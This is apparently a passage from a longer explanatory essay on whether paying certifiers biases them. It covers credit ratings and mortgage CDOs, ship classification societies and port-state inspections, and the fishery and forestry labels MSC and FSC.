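Bond investors have good reason to want honest ratings because they lose money if the borrower cannot pay, whereas buyers of carbon credits lose nothing if the credits are worthless. For about sixty years, bond investors paid for the ratings. Since the early 1970s, borrowers have paid most of the bill. The change seems to have raised the ratings of ordinary corporate bonds slightly. It did far more damage in complex mortgage-backed securities, where a few banks supplied most of the business and could redesign a security until it earned the grade they wanted.

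### Why investors stopped paying

A bond is a loan that investors can trade, and a credit rating is an opinion on whether the borrower, called the issuer, will repay it. Standard & Poor's (S&P) rates bonds from AAA (extremely strong capacity to pay) through AA, A and BBB down to D (default). Pluses and minuses divide most grades into smaller steps called notches. Bonds rated BBB− or better are "investment grade", and the rest are speculative, or "junk".

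John Moody published the first public ratings of American railroad bonds in 1909 (White 2013, *An Assessment of the Credit Rating Agencies*). These were the first public ratings of any kind, and he sold them to investors in a printed manual. The firms that became S&P and Fitch had entered the business by 1924 and also charged investors. Charging investors made sense because studying a railroad's finances takes time, and the buyers of a manual could share the cost.

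Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, and S&P did the same for corporate bonds in 1974. One likely reason is the photocopier, since an investor who could copy a colleague's ratings manual did not need to buy one. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) cites White's earlier observation that the switch coincided with the spread of cheap copying. Issuers were willing to pay because a better rating lets them borrow at a lower interest rate.

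Regulation gave issuers another reason to pay. Starting with banks in 1936, American regulators wrote ratings into the rules on what financial institutions could hold and how much capital they needed to cover possible losses. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) created a list of recognised agencies whose ratings counted under these rules. The list helped to entrench the switch to issuer payment, though it came too late to explain it. Many large investors could not buy a bond without a recognised rating, so issuers needed one even if nobody found it informative. Mergers later reduced the list to Moody's, S&P and Fitch, and the SEC admitted no new agency until 2003.

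### Buying the best of several opinions

Published ratings can be too high even if every agency is honest. Suppose three agencies examine a security that deserves an A. Each is equally likely to rate it correctly, one notch too high or one notch too low, so each agency's ratings are correct on average. But if the issuer collects all three ratings and publishes only the highest, the published rating will be too high in 19 cases out of 27 and too low in just one. On average it will be two-thirds of a notch too high. With two agencies the average error is four-ninths of a notch, and with one it is zero.

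Issuers gain more from shopping for ratings when the agencies disagree more. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2008) uses this to explain why a payment system dating from the 1970s caused so little visible trouble for thirty years. Agencies nearly agree about a simple security, so its issuer gains little by hiding a rating and does better to publish them all, because well-informed investors will pay more. Agencies disagree more about a complex security. If the agencies in the example erred by three notches instead of one, the published rating would be two notches too high on average. Shopping becomes profitable beyond a certain level of complexity, and an issuer that intends to shop has a reason to make its next security even more complex.

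The argument also depends on investors taking ratings at face value. Investors who knew that an issuer had hidden two of three ratings would discount the one it published.

Bolton and colleagues explain that issuers could shop for ratings cheaply because an agency usually earned its fee only if the issuer chose to publish its rating. They quote Brian Clarkson, then president of Moody's ratings business, acknowledging that "there is a lot of rating shopping that goes on". He added that the market did not know which agencies had seen a deal without being hired to rate it.

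### Shading an opinion to keep a customer

An agency can also inflate a rating, which means publishing one that its own analysts do not believe. The boiler example's inequality applies here too, and in the model that Bolton and colleagues use, the agency is exposed only if a bad security defaults. Suppose half of all securities are bad, analysts can tell good from bad 90% of the time, and bad securities default 10% of the time. If the agency gives a good rating to a security that its analysts think is bad, it has a 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%, chance of being exposed. If exposure would cost it $20 million in future business, the expected loss is $1.8 million, so the agency would not inflate the rating for a fee of $1 million.

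If rising house prices let even shaky borrowers refinance, so that only 4% of bad securities default, the chance of exposure falls to 3.6% and the expected loss to $720,000. The same $1 million fee is now enough to buy a false rating. Booms also bring in more investors who trust ratings blindly, so a good rating is worth more to the issuer and the agency can charge more for it.

A bank that brings the agency ten deals a year can threaten to withdraw all $10 million in fees, and the agency in this example would then inflate the rating even without a boom. In an SEC sample that Bolton and colleagues cite, just 12 banks arranged 80% of deals backed by subprime mortgages, which are home loans to people with poor credit.

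Agency executives have always replied that they would never risk their reputation for a fee. Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, examined this claim in a formal model and found that it holds only if an agency earns a large enough share of its income from products other than complex ones. Presumably the agency would risk losing that other income, which comes from ratings that are easier to check. Once complex products become a major source of income, the agency is sometimes too lax, and when its reputation is good enough it always inflates its ratings. A good reputation makes cheating more profitable because investors believe the false rating. An agency can therefore spend years building trust with honest ratings and then profit from inflated ones.

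Mathis and colleagues also found that, other things being equal, the share of subprime mortgage securities rated AAA had risen over the previous eight years. This fits their model, but the share would also have risen if the agencies had sincerely become too optimistic about housing.

### Ordinary bonds after the switch

For four years Moody's charged issuers while S&P still charged investors, and both rated many of the same bonds. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) uses this as a natural experiment, comparing the two agencies' ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's gave higher ratings until July 1974, when S&P began charging issuers. S&P's ratings then rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. Because Moody's rated the same bonds throughout, a general improvement in corporate finances cannot explain the change.

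The average increase was about a fifth of a rating category, as if one bond in five had moved up from A to AA. This lowered the interest rate by roughly a tenth of a percentage point, saving the issuer about $51,000 a year at 1974 prices. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds whose issuers had more to gain from a better grade or probably paid higher fees. This is strong evidence that the fee influenced S&P, since a change of method made for other reasons would have affected other bonds too. But the increase was measured against Moody's ratings, not later defaults, which doesn't rule out the possibility that S&P's old ratings were a little too harsh.

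Becker and Milbourn studied a different change, the growth of Fitch into a serious rival to Moody's and S&P. In the typical industry, Fitch issued fewer than one corporate bond rating in ten in 1997 and about a third by 2007, but it grew much faster in some industries than in others. Moody's and S&P became less accurate where Fitch grew most, the opposite of what we would expect if competition improved ratings. When Fitch's share was 14 percentage points higher, the two older agencies' ratings were one notch higher for about one firm in five, or one in nine after allowing for fixed differences between firms and for changes in their finances. Ratings also became worse at predicting default. Firms with a junk rating were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as firms with an investment-grade rating where Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely where it was high.

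Shopping cannot easily explain this result, because Moody's and S&P rate nearly every publicly sold American corporate bond whether or not the issuer pays. Becker and Milbourn think competition reduced the profits an agency could expect from a good reputation (a smaller L in the boiler example), so the agencies had less reason to protect it.

The finding is disputed. Fitch may have grown fastest in industries whose ratings would have risen anyway, for reasons the data do not capture. Becker and Milbourn tried to rule this out by predicting Fitch's later growth from its position in 1995. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015), which re-examined the question, used another method to control for unobserved differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings. Becker and Milbourn also mention a study in which the quality of insurance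 companies' ratings improved after S&P challenged a single established agency. The evidence that a third rater does harm is therefore much weaker than the evidence that charging issuers raised S&P's ratings.

### How mortgages became AAA

Suppose a bank buys $100 million of mortgages and sells investors the right to the monthly payments, divided into slices. The lower slices, worth $30 million, absorb the first losses. The top slice, worth $70 million, loses money only if losses exceed $30 million, so it may earn an AAA rating even though no single mortgage in the pool would. A collateralised debt obligation, or CDO, repeats the process with a pool of bonds or loans, which may include slices of earlier mortgage deals. Investors accept a lower return on AAA slices, so the bank wants the top slice to be as large as possible.

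The agency had to estimate how large the top slice could safely be. This depended heavily on whether the borrowers would default at the same time, and the agency had little history to go on. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2009) used one major agency's data on 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007 to compare the AAA share that the agency's own model supported with the share that the agency approved.

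In 84% of cases, the agency had approved a larger AAA share than its model implied, and the average AAA share was 12.1 percentage points larger than the model implied. The additions were largest for the weakest deals. In the fifth of CDOs with the smallest model-implied AAA share, the model implied 42.6% and the agency approved 69.4%. In the strongest fifth, the model implied about 85% and the agency added almost nothing. Neither the manager's experience nor protections such as insurance explained the additions.

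The agency had also published a maximum default rate for each grade. Before April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA slices met only its standard for AA. Griffin and Tang estimate that if the agency had followed both its model and its published standards, the slices it rated AAA would have averaged BBB, at the bottom of investment grade. Investors would then have valued the 916 deals at about $86 billion less.

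The CDOs with the largest additions later had more downgrades, so the analysts' judgement made the ratings worse. Griffin and Tang could not observe the analysts' motives, and an analyst may have good reasons to overrule a model. The SEC searched more than two million emails and found only a few that embarrassed the agencies. In the most famous, from April 2007, an analyst complained that the model missed half of a deal's risk, but added that "it could be structured by cows and we would rate it".

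The agencies' main defence was that they had made an honest mistake by underestimating how many mortgages across the country could fail together, as had most banks and regulators. That mistake surely explains part of the disaster, but not why the agency in Griffin and Tang's study departed from its own model so often in the same direction, or why ratings depended partly on the customer. Bolton and colleagues cite one study in which agencies rated the largest issuers of structured products more favourably, and another in which issuers tended to stay with an agency that had given them a good early rating.

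Evidence also suggests that issuers shopped for favorable ratings. Ichimura (2009), discussing *The Credit Rating Crisis* by Efraim Benmelech and Jennifer Dlugosz, reports their finding that slices of mortgage-related CDOs rated by only one agency, especially S&P, were more likely to be downgraded by January 2008, and fell further. This would be expected if issuers had dropped the less favorable ratings. By October 2008, Citigroup, AIG and Merrill Lynch had together written off more than $93 billion on mortgage-related CDOs.

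### Why corporate ratings held up better

Collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) defaulted significantly more often than ordinary corporate bonds with the same ratings, according to a column by Skreta and Veldkamp for CEPR, a network of economists. Issuers paid for ratings in both markets, so the fee alone cannot explain the difference.

Access to information probably mattered most. A listed company publishes accounts, so an agency can rate its bonds without its cooperation, and the company gains little by refusing to pay. A bank that has pooled mortgages can withhold the details from an agency it dislikes. Thousands of companies also issue bonds, so most have little power over an agency, whereas losing one of a dozen mortgage banks would have hurt its business.

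Banks could also adjust a security to raise its rating. A bank could move a few million dollars from one slice to another in an afternoon, whereas a company can't change its whole business that easily. Griffin and Tang report that the agencies let bankers use their rating software for free, so the bankers often knew the likely result before they asked for a rating. If a security narrowly missed the rating they wanted, they could alter it until it qualified. The resulting AAA slices had as little protection as the model allowed, so even a small error in the model could mean they were unsafe.

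Corporate bonds also had decades of default records that anyone could use to check an agency's work. Becker and Milbourn cite an earlier study of ratings from 1997 to 2002 in which concern for reputation outweighed conflicts of interest. Reputation seems to restrain an agency reasonably well when outsiders can judge for themselves what it is rating.

### Would investors have paid for the truth?

The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) argues that charging issuers is better than charging investors or having a government produce the ratings. It points out that even among mortgage securities and CDOs, the better-rated ones defaulted less over the following ten years. That is somewhat useful to an investor choosing between two CDOs. However, bank and insurance rules treated an AAA slice of a CDO much like an AAA company bond, so the ratings also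 needed to mean the same thing across markets, and they did not.

The institute's scepticism about investors is better founded. An insurer or pension fund that must hold investment-grade bonds may want a generous rating, because riskier bonds pay more interest than safer ones with the same grade. An investor who already owns a bond does not want a downgrade that forces a sale. Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* quotes the complaint that "ratings quality has surprisingly few friends".

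In 2013, Egan-Jones, a small American firm, was the only recognised rating agency that still charged only investors, according to White. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that it tended to upgrade corporate bonds that offered higher yields. Such upgrades would help its subscribers hold riskier bonds without setting aside more capital. However, Han Xia, a finance scholar, found that S&P's ratings of a company became more informative after Egan-Jones began to cover it. A rival that issuers do not pay may therefore improve the market even if it has biases of its own.

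White therefore prefers that regulators stop relying on the major agencies' ratings. Investors would then have less reason to want flattering ratings, whoever paid for them, and smaller advisers could compete on accuracy. This reform would not have protected investors who trusted the AAA label even though no rule required them to.

### What the agencies paid afterwards

In June 2008 the three big rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, to charge for mortgage ratings in advance, whatever the result. Congress later told the SEC to study a plan for a public board to assign raters to structured securities, but the SEC never adopted it.

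The US government sued S&P for fraud in February 2013 over its ratings of mortgage securities and CDOs from 2004 to 2007. S&P settled in February 2015, paying $1.375 billion to the federal government, 19 states and the District of Columbia. It did not admit to breaking the law, but it signed a statement of facts acknowledging that it had considered the effect on its relationships with issuers when it decided whether to update its CDO model. This acknowledgment is the most direct evidence that the wish for business influenced the ratings process. Moody's reached a similar settlement in January 2017, for $864 million.

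These payments were large, but the agencies could afford them. By White's figures, S&P's ratings business made an operating profit of $850 million in 2012, and Moody's as a whole made $1.1 billion. At that rate, S&P's settlement cost it about nineteen months' profit and Moody's cost it about nine. Together they paid $2.2 billion, roughly 2% of what Citigroup, AIG and Merrill Lynch had written off. They also paid eight to thirteen years after issuing the ratings, when many of the managers responsible had left their jobs.

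Customers hardly punished the agencies. Moody's revenue grew from $457 million in 1997 to $2.3 billion in 2007, $2.8 billion in 2012 and more than $7 billion in 2024. All three major agencies had failed together, and regulations and investment contracts still required a rating. That made it hard for investors to ignore an agency they had caught lying, which the models of reputation assume they will do.

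### Ratings that the public never sees

In 2026 issuers still pay for most ratings, and the same three agencies still dominate the market. New entrants have mostly adopted the same practice of charging issuers. According to White, Kroll and Morningstar each bought a small agency that charged investors, then moved towards charging issuers. Egan-Jones has since built a business in private ratings that issuers pay for.

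The main worry now is private credit, meaning loans that investment funds and insurers make directly to companies without selling bonds to the public. American life insurers hold a growing amount of it. An insurer needs more capital when its loans are riskier, and for many private loans the measure of risk is a rating that an agency issues in a private letter. The borrower wants a high rating to borrow cheaply, and the insurer wants one to hold less capital, so making the insurer pay for the rating would not remove the pressure for leniency.

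Private loans also resemble mortgage securities more than corporate bonds. Outsiders cannot see the borrower's accounts or the rating, the loans seldom trade, and an agency that refuses a good grade may lose a lender that brings dozens of loans a year. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which coordinates the American states' insurance regulators, compared a small sample of private ratings with its own analysts' assessments and found that the private ratings were nearly three notches higher on average. The sample may not have been typical, and the analysts may have been too strict, but a gap that wide could separate an investment-grade loan from junk.

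In October 2025 the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, warned that smaller agencies may have commercial reasons to rate insurers' private loans generously. The following month Colm Kelleher, the chairman of UBS, compared insurers' search for favourable ratings to what banks did with structured credit before the 2008 crisis, though he had an interest in the matter because banks compete with private lenders. Since January 2026 the insurance commissioners' analysts have been able to challenge a rating they consider at least three notches too high, and to substitute their own assessment when calculating how much capital an insurer needs. The borrower can still choose and pay its agency, but a lenient rating is less useful to an insurer if the regulator can overrule it.

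## Why do shipowners pay the societies that inspect their ships, and does it work?

A shipowner chooses and pays the society that inspects its ship, much as a bond issuer chooses and pays a rating agency, and can switch societies if it dislikes the result. The market still seems to work fairly well. Port inspectors in Europe and Canada blame one of the twelve leading societies for a ship's detention in only about one inspection in 400. These inspectors work for governments and publish their results for each society, which probably does more than the courts to keep the societies careful. But a port inspection can easily miss the kind of hidden corrosion that sank the tanker Erika in 1999.

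### What a classification society does

The first ship inspectors worked for insurers. In 1760 marine insurers at Lloyd's coffee house in London formed a committee to assess the ships they were asked to cover, according to *Classification societies* (2022) by the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS). IACS's twelve members class more than 90% of the world's trading tonnage. The early registers graded each hull with a vowel and its equipment with a letter, later a number, which is where the expression "A1" comes from. Ships are no longer graded this way and are now either in class or out of it.

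A classification society writes technical rules for a ship's hull, engines, steering and other essential systems. It checks the plans for a new ship against these rules and sends surveyors to the shipyard and the sea trials. Once the ship is in service, surveyors return every year. Each five-year cycle also includes a more thorough intermediate survey and a renewal survey. The renewal survey can take weeks and usually involves measuring the thickness of the steel with ultrasound. A surveyor who finds damage can set a "condition of class", a repair the owner must finish by a deadline. But surveyors examine only samples of the structure, and they rely on the owner to report any damage between visits. IACS stresses that a class certificate confirms compliance with the society's own rules and does not guarantee that the ship is safe.

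Societies also work for governments. The flag state, which is the country whose flag a ship flies, has to enforce international treaties on safety and pollution. Maritime Matrix Today's *Significance of Classification Society in the Maritime Industry* (2023) explains that enforcement requires offices around the world, so many flag states delegate the inspections to societies. The American Bureau of Shipping (ABS) is authorized to act for roughly 90 flag states, according to Maritime Page's *Ship classification society*. Surveyors usually inspect for both the society and the flag state on the same visit, and the owner pays.

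A shipowner needs a classification certificate to register and insure a ship, according to Bunkerist's *Ship classification society*, and banks look for one before they lend. But more than 50 organisations offer some form of classification, so the owner doesn't have to use any particular society.

### Class hopping

Suppose a surveyor tells the owner of a 22-year-old tanker to replace corroded steel at a cost of $2 million. If another society would accept the ship after $200,000 of repairs, the owner saves $1.8 million by moving, and the new society gains a customer. Moving a ship to a more lenient society, known as class hopping, is a form of certifier shopping. But shipowners have less room to exploit honest disagreement between certifiers than issuers of mortgage securities had, because two surveyors who measure the same steel plate should get nearly the same thickness.

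In *Do Port State Control Inspections Influence Flag- and Class-hopping Phenomena in Shipping?*, Cariou and Wolff (2011) studied six years of port inspections covering 7,500 vessels. Ships in relatively poor condition were more likely to change flag and society, especially if they had done so before. This suggests that some owners were avoiding scrutiny, although it doesn't show that the new societies were more lenient. Owners of worn-out ships might also switch to save on fees.

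IACS's *Procedure for Transfer of Class* (2021) sets duties for both the society that loses a ship and the one that gains it. If the ship is at least 15 years old, the owner must first complete all overdue surveys and conditions of class to the old society's satisfaction, according to Lloyd's Register's *Transfer of class*. The tanker's owner would therefore have to replace the steel before changing societies. Societies still compete for each other's customers, and ABS advertises transfers from other IACS members as potentially "quick, simple and relatively inexpensive". The bigger gap is that IACS can bind only its own members, so an owner can still take a bad ship to one of the dozens of organisations outside it.

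### The Erika and a missed diagnosis

On 11 December 1999 the Erika, a 24-year-old Maltese-flagged tanker carrying 30,884 tonnes of heavy fuel oil, suffered a structural failure in bad weather in the Bay of Biscay. It sank the next day, and the oil spread along several hundred kilometres of French coast. The Italian society RINA had classed the ship. According to ITIC's *Erika*, experts appointed by the French courts blamed severe corrosion in the ballast tanks, which they said RINA should have detected in its surveys that year.

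The experts' findings are strong evidence that RINA did its job badly, but not that it did so to please a customer, because a rushed or incompetent surveyor employed by a government could have missed the same corrosion.

The oil company Total, which had chartered the Erika, also failed to check the ship carefully enough, even though it had a great deal to lose from a spill. Total had a procedure for vetting the ships it used, and the French courts found that a proper inspection under that procedure would have revealed the ship's weaknesses, according to a summary in the CML CMI Database, a collection of maritime judgments.

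The courts convicted RINA of causing pollution, along with Total and the heads of the companies that owned and managed the ship. According to IOPC Funds (2019), which compensates victims of oil spills, France's highest court upheld the convictions in September 2012, nearly thirteen years after the sinking. The civil damages came to €203.8 million, and each defendant was liable for the full amount. An international treaty protects some providers of services to a ship from such claims, but RINA lost that protection because the court found it had been reckless.

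### The Prestige and the cost of moving first

The Prestige, launched in 1976, broke up off Spain in November 2002 and spilled about 63,000 tonnes of oil. ABS had classed the ship throughout its working life, so class hopping played no part in its loss. The US Second Circuit appeals court's ruling in *Reino de España v. American Bureau of Shipping* (2012) describes what ABS did in the three years before the ship broke up.

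In February 2000, after the Erika sank, ABS proposed that the leading societies immediately tighten their surveys of old tankers. The other societies rejected or postponed some of the proposals and weakened others, and ABS did not go ahead with any of them alone. The societies did agree to require two surveyors at major surveys of large tankers from 1 July 2001. The Prestige had completed its last renewal survey on 19 May 2001, with no more than one surveyor present at a time. ABS also announced a review of its records on 900 ships more than 20 years old, but never meaningfully carried it out.

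After the Castor, another tanker it classed, nearly broke up, ABS concluded in October 2001 that surveyors should inspect combined cargo and ballast tanks every year on certain older tankers. It had not put this into effect by May 2002, when a surveyor in the United Arab Emirates passed the Prestige without inspecting the tank where the failure that sank the ship later began.

The ruling does not explain why ABS would not act alone, but competition is a likely reason. A society that demands more inspections than its rivals takes more of its customers' time and money. Common rules remove that disadvantage. IACS has since adopted common rules for the hulls of tankers and bulk carriers ordered from April 2006 onwards, and members cannot opt out of them. The rules prevent societies from competing by accepting weaker designs, but a society can still compete by inspecting old ships less carefully.

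### Who can make a society pay?

Spain sued ABS in New York for $5 billion. According to ITIC's *Prestige*, the trial court refused to hold that societies owe a duty to every coastal state their mistakes might harm. The appeals court left that question open and ruled in 2012 that Spain had not produced enough evidence of recklessness. Spain had already conceded that proving negligence would not be enough.

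France sued ABS in Bordeaux in 2010. ABS claimed the legal immunity of the Bahamas, the Prestige's flag state. France's highest court ruled in 2019 that a society can share a state's immunity only when it issues certificates on that state's behalf, not when it classes a ship for the owner, according to the CML CMI Database. The Bordeaux court still dismissed the case in February 2025 because France had sued too late. France has appealed, according to IOPC Funds' *Siniestros que afectan a los FIDAC* (2025).

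RINA has faced another case over a ferry it had certified, the Al-Salam Boccaccio 98, which sank in the Red Sea in 2006, killing more than 1,000 people. The EU's top court ruled in 2020 that survivors and victims' families could sue RINA in Italy, according to Agence Europe's *Italian companies which certified a sinking Panamanian vessel*.

How much a society can expect to lose from a disaster depends heavily on where and how soon the victims sue. Even a society that loses in court may not pay until many years after the survey, so the threat of a lawsuit alone would be a weak reason to fail a paying customer's ship.

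### Port inspectors who name the society

Under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding (Paris MoU), European countries and Canada inspect foreign ships in their ports. If inspectors find serious defects, they can detain the ship until the owner fixes them. They also judge whether the society that certified the ship was responsible for missing the defects. In 2025 they carried out 16,474 inspections and detained ships 688 times, according to the Paris MoU's *Port State Control* (2026). They blamed a society in about 100 of those detentions.

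The following figures, for a selection of societies, cover 2023 to 2025.

| Society | Inspections | Detentions blamed on the society | Rate | Performance rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABS | 6,270 | 5 | 0.08% | High |
| DNV | 18,350 | 26 | 0.14% | High |
| Lloyd's Register | 11,729 | 25 | 0.21% | High |
| Bureau Veritas | 12,261 | 31 | 0.25% | High |
| RINA | 6,878 | 25 | 0.36% | High |
| Nippon Kaiji Kyokai | 8,908 | 42 | 0.47% | High |
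| Phoenix Register of Shipping | 700 | 8 | 1.14% | Medium |
| International Naval Surveys Bureau | 539 | 14 | 2.60% | Medium |
| Bulgarian Register of Shipping | 273 | 11 | 4.03% | Low |
| Hellas Naval Bureau of Shipping | 106 | 6 | 5.66% | Low |

The twelve IACS members together had 172 such detentions in 69,352 inspections, or 0.25%. The other organisations on the list had 130 in 4,832, or 2.7%, nearly eleven times the IACS rate. Both groups charge the owners whose ships they inspect, so being paid by the owner does not by itself make a society lax.

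Careful owners may prefer well-known societies, so the gap doesn't prove that IACS surveyors are eleven times as strict. The Polish society's record suggests that a society's fleet, or luck, can affect its rate a good deal. The Polish society's rate was 0.5% in the Paris MoU's ports, but about 2.5% in the Asia-Pacific region from 2022 to 2024, according to Tokyo MoU's *Performance of Recognized Organization* (2025). The two figures are based on only three and five detentions.

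Publishing the results gives owners a reason to avoid a weak society. The Paris MoU uses societies' ratings to help decide which ships to inspect, so a certificate from a poor performer can bring more inspections and delays. The insurer Steamship Mutual also directs the shipowners it covers to the lists, in *Paris MoU Annual Report 2025 Published* (2026). Inspections seem to improve the ships. Cariou, Mejia and Wolff, in *On the effectiveness of port state control inspections*, analysed 874 repeat inspections in Swedish data from 1996 to 2001 and found 63% fewer reported defects at the next inspection. Some of that fall may be due to chance, since a ship inspected at its worst will usually look better next time.

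However, the ratings are too coarse to discipline the biggest societies. The Paris MoU's formula allows a detention rate of around 2%, so DNV could have kept its "high" rating with more than 300 detentions blamed on it, instead of the 26 it had. The Paris MoU reports that the quality of certain societies declined measurably in 2025, but the decline has not yet changed any rating. According to the Paris MoU's *Information on new RO performance calculation*, a new method due in July 2027 will link each serious defect to the certificates that the society issued and will rate even societies with few inspections.

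Port inspectors also see only part of the problem. They find more defects in fire safety than in any other category, and a broken fire door is much easier to spot than corrosion inside a ballast tank. A low detention rate is therefore weak evidence that a society would catch another ship like the Erika. Some of the most dangerous ships sail past Europe without entering its ports. Shipping Telegraph's *Ship detention rate for 2024 rises on European port state control body* describes a growing number of ships that fly a country's flag without its permission and have no genuine registration.

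### Insurers, IACS and the European Commission

Insurers have good reason to want strict surveys. Spanish courts held the Prestige's liability insurer responsible for damage up to its policy limit of $1 billion. EU rules require societies to accept one another's certificates for equipment and materials in appropriate cases, which saves manufacturers from paying for repeated checks. IUMI's *EU Recognised Organisations and Mutual Recognition* (2025), a statement by the marine insurers' association, argues for limiting this recognition to parts that matter little for safety.

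IACS requires its members to follow a common quality scheme. Its commitments in an EU competition case, *Case COMP/39416 Ship Classification*, also define a classification society as one that shipowners and shipbuilders do not control. But the members govern IACS, so it is not an independent supervisor.

The European Commission has stronger powers. A society needs the Commission's recognition before it can inspect ships on behalf of EU flag states, and it must apply the same standards to every ship on its register, whatever the flag, according to EUR-Lex's *EU sea safety*. According to the European Parliament's *Common rules and standards for ship inspection and survey organisations. Recast*, the Commission can fine a society for serious or repeated failures, for worsening performance that reveals serious internal shortcomings, or for deliberately misleading it. The Commission can also withdraw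 recognition, and under *Regulation (EC) No 391/2009* (2009) it must consider accidents involving the society's ships when deciding whether to do so.

The threat of losing recognition is probably more credible for a small society than a large one. Port inspectors checked about 5,500 ships with DNV certificates in 2025 alone, and if DNV lost its recognition, many owners would need new certificates at once. The UN's carbon-credit board had a similar difficulty when it depended on a handful of validators.

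### Why ships fare better than mortgages

The biggest advantage of ship inspection is probably that someone else can repeat it. A government inspector, whom the owner doesn't choose, can board a ship soon after a society's surveyor has left. Mortgage securities and carbon credits were much harder for outsiders to check. Port inspections raise the chance of exposure (p in the boiler example), at least for visible faults.

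The largest societies also depend far less on the fees from one poorly maintained tanker than the rating agencies did on those from a big mortgage bank, because they class thousands of ships. An owner with a large fleet has more bargaining power, though, and port statistics do not show whether societies treat such owners more leniently.

These explanations are inferences from how the market is arranged. To measure the harm done by owners' payments, researchers would have to compare surveyors chosen by owners with surveyors assigned to similar ships by a public body. The Paris MoU's figures don't allow that comparison, because they cover societies that owners choose and pay.

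## Do forestry and fishery labels go easy on the producers who pay?

The Marine Stewardship Council (MSC) owns the blue label on certified wild fish, and the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) owns the tree-and-tick label on wood and paper. Environmental groups and companies set up both non-profits in the 1990s. Fishing fleets and forest managers choose and pay the firms that inspect them, as shipowners do, but no government publishes a record of how often each firm missed a problem. In forestry, producers seem to prefer lenient inspectors and will pay extra for them. The evidence on fisheries is more mixed. Much of the dispute there concerns the MSC itself, whose income grows with the amount of fish sold under its label.

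### Who pays whom

A fleet that wants the MSC label for its cod hires a private certifier. The certifier scores the fishery against the MSC's standard, submits its work to outside reviewers, publishes a report and returns for annual audits. *Seafood Stewardship in Crisis* (Jacquet, Pauly and colleagues, 2010) cites media reports that an assessment cost about $15,000 to $150,000 and annual audits about $75,000.

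None of that money goes to the MSC, which earns its income when a brand or shop puts the label on a product. It charges a royalty of 0.5% of wholesale value, falling in steps to 0.3% on sales above £40 million a year, plus an annual fee of £200 to £4,000. If each rate applies only to the sales within its band, a company that sells £50 million of labelled fish a year owes £204,000.

FSC collects its money through certifiers. A forest manager or sawmill pays a certifier, and FSC charges the certifier an annual administration fee that depends on its clients. For companies that process or trade wood, the fee rises with their turnover from forest products. In *Annual Administration Fee (AAF)* (2025), FSC announced a 5.7% increase from January 2026 and asked certifiers to adjust their prices, so producers presumably bear the cost.

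The figures below come from MSC's *Progress and Partnership in Sustainable Seafood*, FSC's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) and FSC's *Consolidated Financial Statements* (2025).

| | MSC | FSC |
|---|---|---|
| Certified | 624 fisheries, with 18.4% of the wild marine catch | 171.4 million hectares of forest |
| Annual income | £36.9 million (2025–26) | $81.0 million (2024) |
| Main source | Label licensing, 93% | Annual administration fees, 86% |
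| Who pays it | Companies that sell labelled fish | Certifiers, which charge their clients |
| Who checks the certifiers | ASI | ASI, which FSC owns |

Assurance Services International (ASI), the accreditor for both labels, earned $8.4 million in 2024. Isman's theoretical model in *Three essays on the economics of voluntary certification* (2024) suggests that an accreditor should not be a profit-maximising company. FSC's ownership may protect ASI from pressure to maximise profit, but it also means that ASI answers to an organisation that loses income when producers lose their certificates.

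### The certifier's temptation and the label owner's

Fishery and forest certifiers have the same reason to be lenient as the boiler certifier Northgate, but less to lose from a scandal. Shoppers see the label, not the certifier's name, so all the certifiers using that label share the damage. Suppose ten certifiers of equal size use one label, and a scandal would cost them $20 million in future fees together. The guilty certifier would lose only $2 million. If a lenient verdict saves it $1 million in fees, leniency is profitable whenever the chance of exposure is below 50%. For Northgate, which stood to lose the whole $20 million, the threshold was 5%. The accreditor's threat to suspend a certifier therefore has to provide most of the deterrent.

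A label owner gains nothing when a producer moves from a strict certifier to a lenient one, and it has good reason to punish a certifier that endangers the label. But it earns more when more producers qualify, so it may prefer an easy standard and avoid looking hard for mistakes.

The MSC usually replies to critics that it receives no money for assessments or certifications. That is true, and it is a good answer to the charge that the MSC sells certificates, but the MSC still has an interest in growth. Its *Trustees' Report and Consolidated Accounts* (2025) acknowledges this interest by calling certified fish "the fuel that facilitates the generation of ecolabel royalty income". The MSC aims to engage more than a third of the world's marine catch by 2030. In March 2026 the figure was 19.5%, including fisheries still under assessment or working towards it.

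The MSC now depends on royalties, but most of its £8 million budget in 2008–09 came from charitable donations. Licensing supplied about 73% of its income by 2016 and 93% a decade later.

Hundreds of fisheries supply the labelled fish, but a few are very large. The Alaska pollock fishery catches nearly 1.5 million tonnes a year, about a tenth of the catch engaged with the MSC. The MSC could survive for a while without that fishery, since it has funds of £46.6 million, more than it spends in a year.

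### Objections to certified fisheries

Jacquet and colleagues, a group of marine scientists, argued in *Nature* that certifiers who read the MSC's rules generously could expect more work. They pointed to several doubtful certifications. A certifier had recommended renewing the Alaska pollock fishery's certificate even though the spawning stock had fallen by 64% in five years. Another recommendation covered Antarctic toothfish, a species so little known that nobody had collected its eggs or larvae.

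These cases show more about the standard than about bias. The MSC's criteria allowed certification of a fishery on a depleted stock if the fishing would demonstrably lead to recovery, and an honest certifier can easily be too optimistic about that. The pollock stock did recover over the following years. Jacquet and colleagues wanted the MSC to certify only fisheries that were already sustainable, which would be safer but would give a damaged fishery less reason to improve.

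Opponents of a Marine Stewardship Council (MSC) certification can object before it takes effect. *A review of formal objections to Marine Stewardship Council fisheries certifications* (Christian, Ainley and colleagues, 2013) reports that conservation groups and others had filed 19 formal objections by 2013 and won one. The MSC had certified more than 170 fisheries by then. The review concluded that the MSC's principles were too lenient and left too much to the certifier's discretion.

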